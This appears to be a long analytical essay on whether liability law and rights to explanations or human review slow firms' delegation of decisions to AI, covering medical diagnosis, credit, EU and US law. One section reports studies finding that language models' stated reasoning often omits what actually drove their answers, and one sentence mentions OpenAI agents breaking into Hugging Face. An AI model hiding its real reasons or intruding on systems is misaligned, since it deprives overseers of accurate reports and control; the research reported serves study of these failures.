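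Once machine diagnosis becomes the standard of care, a hospital that relies on it has taken reasonable care even when a diagnosis turns out wrong, while a hospital that relies on doctors has to explain why it chose the more error-prone method. Likewise, a doctor who wrongly overrules the machine can expect a lawsuit, but a patient will struggle to win against one who accepted a wrong but plausible diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues make an exception for diagnoses so absurd that any doctor should have noticed the error.

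An experiment published in 2025 by Michael Bernstein and colleagues gives this some support. Americans acting as jurors read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and 73 per cent did when an AI had found the bleeding. When the AI had missed it too, 50 per cent did, though the difference from 56 per cent may be chance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that jurors penalise radiologists for disagreeing with a correct AI than that they favour those who agree with a wrong one.

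Froomkin and colleagues accept that opacity would be a handicap in court. A hospital that used an opaque system could defend a diagnosis on its merits, but might have to admit that nobody knew how the system had reached it. The hospital could still cite the system's success rate, and once that rate sets the standard for reasonable care, a good record may matter more to the court than an explanation.

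The law could also push hospitals towards a system that isn't better. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined this, but patients kept winning malpractice verdicts, and American hospitals still used the monitors in about 85 per cent of births. Courts that adopt an AI system as the standard based on early trials could be just as slow to change their minds.

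### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Froomkin and colleagues wrote about a future in which AI had proved better at diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* suggesting that this future is close. Its system, MAI-DxO, starts with a patient's main complaint, then chooses questions and tests one at a time. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1 per cent for generalist physicians who could look things up. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 per cent. The tests it ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

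Hospitals may not need Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9 per cent of the hard cases right. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 85 per cent on the emergency cases with or without MAI-DxO. If a widely available model does this well, a hospital will find it hard to argue that the better method was unavailable.

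The gap on the hard cases matters less in law than it may seem, because such patients normally go to specialists or whole teams, while the study's physicians were generalists working alone. A court would compare a cardiologist with other cardiologists. The emergency cases are closer to what a generalist might have to defend in court, though even these were not a fair sample of people who come to an emergency department. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, all the patients had been admitted to hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so the study can't show how often the system would find disease in people who could safely go home.

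The cases were also simulations based on written records. When a record didn't contain the answer to a question, another AI could make one up. Nobody had to take a history from a frightened or confused patient, or notice that he was short of breath. The scoring also had weaknesses, since clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency records corrected the official diagnosis in 13. Because nobody received treatment, the study couldn't measure whether patients would have recovered faster or whether the system's mistakes would have hurt them more than a doctor's.

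In a *Lancet* study described in TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, interviewed 98 patients before their appointments while clinicians watched. The clinicians never had to stop a conversation for safety, though they added clarifications in five cases and the researchers found one made-up statement. With a sample this small, the true rate of safety stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The study suggests that such a system can talk to patients safely under supervision, but not that it diagnoses them better than a doctor.

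Microsoft plans a trial with patients at a Boston hospital, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026). A good result in that trial would be much stronger evidence in a malpractice case than the simulations are. For now, a doctor is probably not negligent merely for not consulting an AI, but that possibility no longer seems remote.

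### Requiring a doctor as well

Froomkin and colleagues welcome better diagnoses, but worry about what happens once most doctors in a specialty are gone. AI systems learn largely from doctors' judgements. If machines made nearly every diagnosis, later systems would learn from the decisions of earlier ones. If a system always mistook one disease for another, and doctors always treated patients accordingly, the records would contain no examples of the right treatment, and perhaps nobody would notice the error.

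A short reply on Equitable Growth's website objects that people still have to judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct, so the danger is a long way off. This is more convincing for mistakes that are discovered at once, as when a surgeon operates and finds no tumour, than for a missed tumour, which may not show for years.

Froomkin and colleagues argue that letting doctors once again defend themselves by showing they followed customary practice would discourage useful technology of every kind, and that hospitals would still replace doctors to save money. A narrower rule would require doctors to consult the AI but protect them when they overruled it, unless they were grossly negligent. Froomkin and colleagues think this would encourage doctors to overrule the AI too often. They would prefer the standard of care to require both the AI and meaningful review by a doctor, with courts deciding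 whether a particular disagreement was reasonable. They admit that hospitals would have to pay for both, and that some patients might no longer be able to afford care.

This remedy might not help the patient whose scan the doctor is reviewing. As the claims reviewer example showed, a person who checks a very accurate system can add more errors than she removes. The remedy would mainly benefit future patients, through the independent judgements that doctors left in the records. This could be a good reason for the rule, but the current patient might reasonably object.

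The remedy also depends on what "meaningful" means. Froomkin and colleagues call the word somewhat vague and hope that lawsuits will make it more precise. In the meantime, a hospital could try to satisfy the rule by rubber-stamping the system's output.

### The supervisor who takes the blame

A doctor who signs in this way may end up in the "moral crumple zone." Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, a person takes the blame for the system's decision, and the system's reputation survives. Wiener expected the reverse, that officials would use a machine to avoid blame for their own decisions.

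The Observer mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber car. The Uber car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture, and the company had asked her to watch a machine for hours in case it made a mistake, which people do badly.

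A firm can delegate decisions to an AI while appearing not to, by having an employee approve each one with little time to check it. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 20 seconds to approve each of the AI's readings. The hospital can truthfully advertise that a doctor makes every diagnosis. If the AI misses a tumour, the record shows her signature but not her workload. She falls behind if she often disagrees with the AI, and she may be sued if she disagrees and is wrong.

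Blaming the person who used a system protects a firm less in civil courts than it might seem. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so a hospital can't usually escape a claim by blaming a radiologist on its staff. It has a better chance if she is an independent contractor, as many American doctors are. Even if the firm pays, the employee may lose her licence or reputation, or face prosecution, and the firm may avoid questions about why it bought the system.

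Firms can also make their customers bear the losses. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan does this with losses its AI agent causes. Like the radiologist, a client may not know why the system acted as it did, and this arrangement makes it harder for him to recover the money from the bank.

### The new European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive increases the legal risk of making opaque systems. The new rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the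 harm, courts can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption, which will be harder if it doesn't understand its own system.

Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the directive does not generally cover services. A patient harmed by diagnostic software can therefore claim against its maker without proving carelessness, while a patient harmed by a doctor will often have to prove it. This resembles the unequal treatment in the hospital example, and should slow delegation somewhat. But not every wrong diagnosis is a defect, because a court has to decide what safety people are entitled to expect, and it might decide they are entitled only to software that does as well as a doctor. The hospital would also usually bear the cost only indirectly, through a higher price for the software.

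The directive is weakest on harm that nobody could foresee. In most countries, makers can still escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A maker might try this defence after a strange failure in an opaque system, though showing that its own engineers overlooked the fault wouldn't be enough.

The directive doesn't cover many of the decisions that firms delegate. It applies to death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost private data, but not to money lost in other ways. A man whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a burst pipe can't use it to claim the money, and someone who misses out on a loan or a job can't use it either. They may have claims under other laws, but they would have to prove more.

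In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault, including against firms that use AI built by others. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that in a debate on 22 October 2026, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while the centre-right said the EU needed less regulation. One Green member wants a new law to cover testing and development as well. Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in the summer.

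Italy has adopted its own AI liability rules without the Commission. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree in force since 30 September that gives anyone harmed by AI a right to evidence and a presumption of causation, and lets victims claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer. The decree also makes it a crime to leave out compulsory human oversight of a high-risk system if the omission endangers life. Firms therefore have a strong reason to appoint a supervisor, but not necessarily to give that person enough time to supervise properly.

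### Air Canada's chatbot and the insurers

In the best-known case against a firm that used AI, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot in 2022 about fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$800, including interest and fees.

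The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a firm gains little by blaming its software for giving a customer false information. The case was easy because the chatbot's answer was in writing and the correct policy was on the same website. A claimant would find it much harder to show that a model had undervalued his house.

Reporters who visited Air Canada's website that week found no chatbot. The case may have led the airline to remove it, though embarrassment is as plausible a reason as the damages. The airline could easily afford to pay C$800, and other companies kept introducing chatbots.

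Insurers have reacted more visibly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professionals. Insurers can cope with many small, unrelated losses, but a fault in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

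Insurance exclusions make some firms more careful and have little effect on others. Suppose a system saves a company £1 million a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing £500 million of harm, an average of £5 million a year. A large company without insurance would have to pay for all the harm, so it would probably keep its staff. A start-up with £5 million of assets could lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only £50,000 a year and it would use the system. If it had to buy full insurance, the premium would be at least £5 million a year, and it would not use the system. When insurers exclude the harm and the law does not require cover, the companies least able to pay for a disaster no longer face this restraint.

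There is better evidence that liability changes what doctors do, though it predates modern AI. Froomkin and colleagues cite research on states that switched from judging doctors by custom to judging them by a national standard of reasonable care. The speed at which doctors there adopted innovations moved towards the national average. Malpractice law therefore seems able to speed up adoption where doctors lag. It is too early for comparable evidence on the new European directive. Countries' preparations were uneven in October, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland had not yet published a draft law.

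### When liability restrains delegation

Liability should restrain delegation most when victims can trace the harm to the system and the defendant can pay for it. A patient with a missed blood clot may have a stored scan that another radiologist can reread. But a job applicant whom a model ranked too low may never learn of the mistake, so the firm may never have to pay.

Liability also slows delegation only while courts compare the system with a competent person. During that time, a firm can safely keep good staff but takes a legal risk if it replaces them with an unproven system. Once a machine becomes the standard, the same law makes it risky to keep people in charge. Accident law should work this way if its only aim is to prevent injuries, since it discourages bad systems and encourages good ones. But it gives firms little reason to preserve the skills they would need to take back control,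 because a hospital that stops training radiologists can be sued for it only after a patient is harmed.

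## Whether rights to an explanation or a human decision slow delegation

Someone refused a loan because a model misjudged her has no claim under the new European liability directive, but she may have a right to know why she was refused or to have a person decide. These rights could slow delegation to opaque systems more directly than liability for damages does. If a bank must explain every refusal and nobody there can explain the model's, it has to find another system or keep its loan officers.

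### Why people want reasons from an accurate system

The most practical reason for a right to an explanation is that it helps people find mistakes. Suppose a bank's model is right about 97 applicants in 100, but refuses Anna because a credit agency has mixed up her record with her cousin's. The accuracy figure doesn't help her correct this, but if the bank tells her that it counted three missed payments, she can show that she never had the account.

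People may also want reasons even when the decision is correct. An official who tells a father that he has lost custody of his children, and adds only that the system is usually right, treats him as a case to process rather than a person who might respond to the reasons.

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) adds a political argument about "algocracy", government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do and understand. He worries here about officials adopting algorithms because they are faster and more accurate, and gradually losing the ability to follow what the algorithms do, rather than about machines seizing power.

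He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding. He models this argument on the philosopher David Estlund's case against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. Estlund thinks that even if experts made better decisions, they would still owe everyone else reasons they could follow.

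Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse, where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the computer. Danaher thinks this level of understanding isn't enough when a government uses force. Taxpayers shouldn't have to accept an investigation merely because the system is good at finding tax evaders. They should be able to examine the factors it uses, though not every detail.

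This is a demanding standard, since few taxpayers understand the tax code either. Danaher replies that people's present dependence on experts is a compromise they should escape if they can. A better reply might be that a taxpayer can hire another expert to dispute a tax inspector's reasoning, but not reasoning that nobody can see. The argument also applies less clearly to a bank, because Anna can go to a different one, though that helps little if every bank relies on the same credit agency.

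Danaher doubts that people can resist algocracy, or that they should. The technology that collects the data is everywhere, and a tax office that gave up its algorithms would catch fewer evaders. Algorithms might also be fairer than prejudiced officials, although he accepts that programmers can build in their own prejudices.

He is almost as doubtful about keeping the algorithms and giving people a role alongside them. A human reviewer can't do much with a system she doesn't understand. If the law allowed only systems that experts could understand, citizens would depend on the experts. He considers giving each citizen an AI assistant to explain the other systems, but people would then depend on whoever made the assistant. He also points out that in the most successful teams of people and chess computers, the people deferred more to the computer. He favours some combination of legal review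 and technology that improves human understanding, though he has little hope that the technology will arrive in time.

The doubt that reviewers can check a system they don't understand seems too sweeping. A loan officer can see that a model has used another person's record without understanding how the model works. The officer needs to understand the model, or make an independent decision, only when the record is right and the conclusion is wrong.

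### Europe's limits on automated decisions

European law has given people some protection against fully automated decisions since a 1995 directive. The current rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). It prohibits these decisions in principle, but according to the National Law Review there are exceptions when the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. In those cases, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

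The word "solely" creates an obvious loophole for companies. A bank can have an employee approve each refusal and argue that a person made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected an argument by SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks, that it only calculated a number and the banks made the decisions. According to the court's summary, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a score is itself an automated decision if banks give it "a determining role" in granting credit. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

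The ruling matters for rubber-stamping because the court considered how much the score influenced the result, not just whether someone at the bank had signed the letter. It doesn't cover every such case. A bank whose staff regularly depart from the score could argue that the score doesn't play a determining role, though it is hard to say how often they would have to depart from it for that argument to succeed.

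The other main ruling concerns explanations. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, and an Austrian court found that it had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires.

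The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) requires the company to explain to such a customer the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't make sense of it. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see. This partly answers Danaher's worry that secrecy laws would block explanations, but it doesn't help with systems that their owners can't explain.

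Article 22 may soon become weaker. The campaign group EDRi (2026) criticises changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025 for replacing a prohibition with a conditional permission. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception. Under that text, a bank could call an automated decision necessary even if a person could have made it, and a person could make nearly every loan decision. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The existing rule therefore still applies.

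### The AI Act and its postponement

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring effective control, in the sense used earlier, of "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system, and they must know that people tend to trust machines too much. Companies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

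Companies don't have to comply yet. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. A developer that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling the same system without meeting the duties. Developers update AI often, so the exemption may not last long for most systems, but it gives firms a reason to keep an old opaque one. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

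The Act's *Article 86* also gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision seriously affects her and she thinks it harms her health, safety or rights. Unlike Article 22, it applies even when a person makes the final decision. It isn't clear whether anyone can use it yet. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the parts postponed. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are postponed. The exemption for older systems may also apply to it. A bank could use either point to argue that the Act doesn't yet require it to give Anna an explanation.

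The list of high-risk uses also has gaps. It includes pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims, so the man with the burst pipe would have to rely on the GDPR.

### American refusal notices

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. They must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. They can't just say that an applicant failed their internal standards or didn't score enough points. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that using a model too complex to understand doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The duty comes from the law and the regulation, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew its guidance.

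The American rule does not give people a right to a human decision, but it is better designed than Article 22 in one respect. It applies whether a person or a machine refused the loan, so a bank cannot avoid it by having an employee sign off on the machine's decision.

### What a bank could tell Anna

Suppose Anna's record is correct this time. A bank's opaque model puts her risk of default at 30 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 20. Nobody there knows how the model combines its 400 inputs, but the staff can change her application and run it again:

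| Change to Anna's application | Predicted risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Income of €34,000 instead of €28,000 | 25% |
| No late payments instead of two | 24% |
| Both of the above | 14% |
| Three years at her address instead of eight months | 19% |

The bank can truthfully tell Anna that it would have approved the loan if she had lived at her address for three years, or if she had earned €34,000 and never paid late. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation in 2017, partly because a company can give one without having to explain its system's internal logic.

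These explanations are post hoc, meaning the bank produces them after the decision, but they are true statements about how the model behaves. They are also the kind of information the European court suggested. They may not be enough by themselves, because the court also wants to know how the bank used her data. The bank's staff could describe the model's inputs and outputs, but not much of what happened in between.

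An American notice would be easier to write. The lender could list "length of residence" and "late payments" as the main reasons, and the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require it to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. So a bank can probably meet the American duty, and perhaps the European one, with a model that nobody understands.

The explanation still lets Anna correct the record if she has really lived there for six years. But suppose she moved eight months ago because she bought a flat near her work. The model may treat a recent move as a sign of an unsettled life, or as a stand-in for something else, such as being an immigrant. Nobody can tell her which, so she can't argue that the reasoning doesn't fit her case. A loan officer could take the flat into account, but only by deciding the case herself.

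The bank also chooses which true statements to give her, and may prefer the least embarrassing. Many companies use software that estimates how much each factor contributed to a decision. Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular methods of this kind often disagree about the same decision. Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown in 2020 that a developer could fool two of these methods. Slack's team built models that decided by race, while the explanations listed harmless factors. To catch this, a regulator would need to test the model as well as read its explanations.

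### Whether AI models give their real reasons

Experiments have found that the explanations language models give for their decisions often leave out what determined those decisions. If a bank asked a model why it refused Anna, the answer would be fluent and specific but might omit the actual reason.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) even when it was wrong. Their explanations hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer.

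Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which might be more revealing. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them in 2025 by slipping hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint should have appeared in its reasoning. It did so 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. A bank therefore can't safely assume that a factor missing from a model's written reasoning played no part in the decision.

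In a few cases, researchers have compared a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with what happened inside it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the answer's size, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one. It had presumably learned to do sums separately from learning to describe them.

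All these models are out of date. A newer one might explain its decisions more accurately, but AISI's finding in December that models are becoming harder to monitor gives little reason to expect that. The bank could test the explanation Anna receives in the same way as before, by changing the factor it names and checking whether the decision changes. If the explanation cites her late payments but the model still refuses her when they are removed, they weren't the whole reason.

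### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin thinks banks and courts shouldn't rely on black box models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90 per cent of the time, it misleads one applicant in ten, and nobody can tell which applicants have been misled.

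Her evidence that readable models can match black boxes includes a model with three short rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, using only age, sex and number of previous offences. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use, though neither was very accurate. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because COMPAS is secret and not necessarily too complex to understand.

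Rudin's evidence on credit is more convincing. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict which borrowers would repay, and then explain it. Her team compared neural networks with simpler methods and found that their accuracy differed by less than 1 per cent, which could have been chance. The team submitted a model that people could understand instead of a black box.

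If this holds generally, Anna's bank could use a readable model, tell her exactly how many points she lost for her address, and let her argue about whether it should count. Rudin suggests that nobody should use a black box for important decisions where a readable model does equally well. A weaker alternative would require companies that sell black boxes to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

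Her claim is less well established for scans, speech and documents. She has built image models that highlight the parts of a picture they rely on, but these are harder to follow than three rules. A small loss of accuracy can also matter to a large bank. If a black box prevented one extra default in every 500 loans of €10,000, a bank with a million such loans would avoid up to €20 million of losses, and might well prefer to keep the black box and pay for explanations.

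A readable model wouldn't by itself slow delegation. The bank could let it make every decision, and might do so sooner because the legal risk would be lower. But people could much more easily check the model, correct it and take back decisions.

### What companies and officials did

There is little evidence on whether these rules have changed practice. After the SCHUFA ruling, Marco Blocher of the campaign group noyb said in its *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs* that automatic refusals based on an incomprehensible score were "a thing of the past", but this was a prediction by one of SCHUFA's opponents. In 2025, SCHUFA announced a simpler score with 12 criteria that people could check for themselves. The ruling may well have contributed, though the company also had a bad public reputation to repair.

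American lending suggests that a duty to give reasons affects which system a firm buys more than whether it buys one. Lenders automated credit decisions on a huge scale after the 1970s, but for decades they relied mainly on scorecards, which add up points for each factor and so make it easy to list the reasons for a decision. Scorecards were also cheap and worked well, so the law may have had little to do with that choice.

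Rights to a human decision have a worse record. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer profile to decide what help an unemployed person could get. Clerks could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1 case in 100. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using flawed systems. In an experiment published by the European Commission's research centre in 2025, about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as a fair one.

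Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when it came with an explanation, whether the recommendation was right or wrong. A rule that requires explanations could therefore lead the bank's staff to approve more recommendations without checking them, even while it helps applicants.

Companies can also avoid a rule by deciding that it doesn't apply to them. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only of tools that largely replace or strongly influence a person's judgement. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Some of the rest may not have used such tools, while others may have decided that the rule didn't apply because their recruiters had enough say, a decision outsiders can't check.

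Courts can sometimes recognize when a human review is only a token one. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the removals, but the court found this review little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated decisions. The drivers had the support of a union and lawyers, which most people who are refused a loan lack.

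### Explaining a paper on video

To test people's understanding directly, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires a video of an author explaining each paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. The reason, according to its programme committee in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

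The rule tests whether at least one person can explain how the proof works, not whether the proof is correct, which a computer can often check. An author could read out a script written by an AI, but other specialists can watch the video and ask questions, and a public failure would be embarrassing.

The video has not kept submissions down. The public list showed 1,665 in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous meetings. There might have been more without the video, and the committee was trying to preserve understanding, not to reduce the use of AI.

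The rule suits a field where authors can hold back a paper until they understand it, and where understanding is much of what readers want. A bank that handles 5,000 applications a day couldn't record a video about each one, but it could ask an employee to explain 20 refusals a month to an outside examiner. She could show how the points added up if the model were readable. If it were opaque, she could report what happened when she changed Anna's address, but not why the change mattered.
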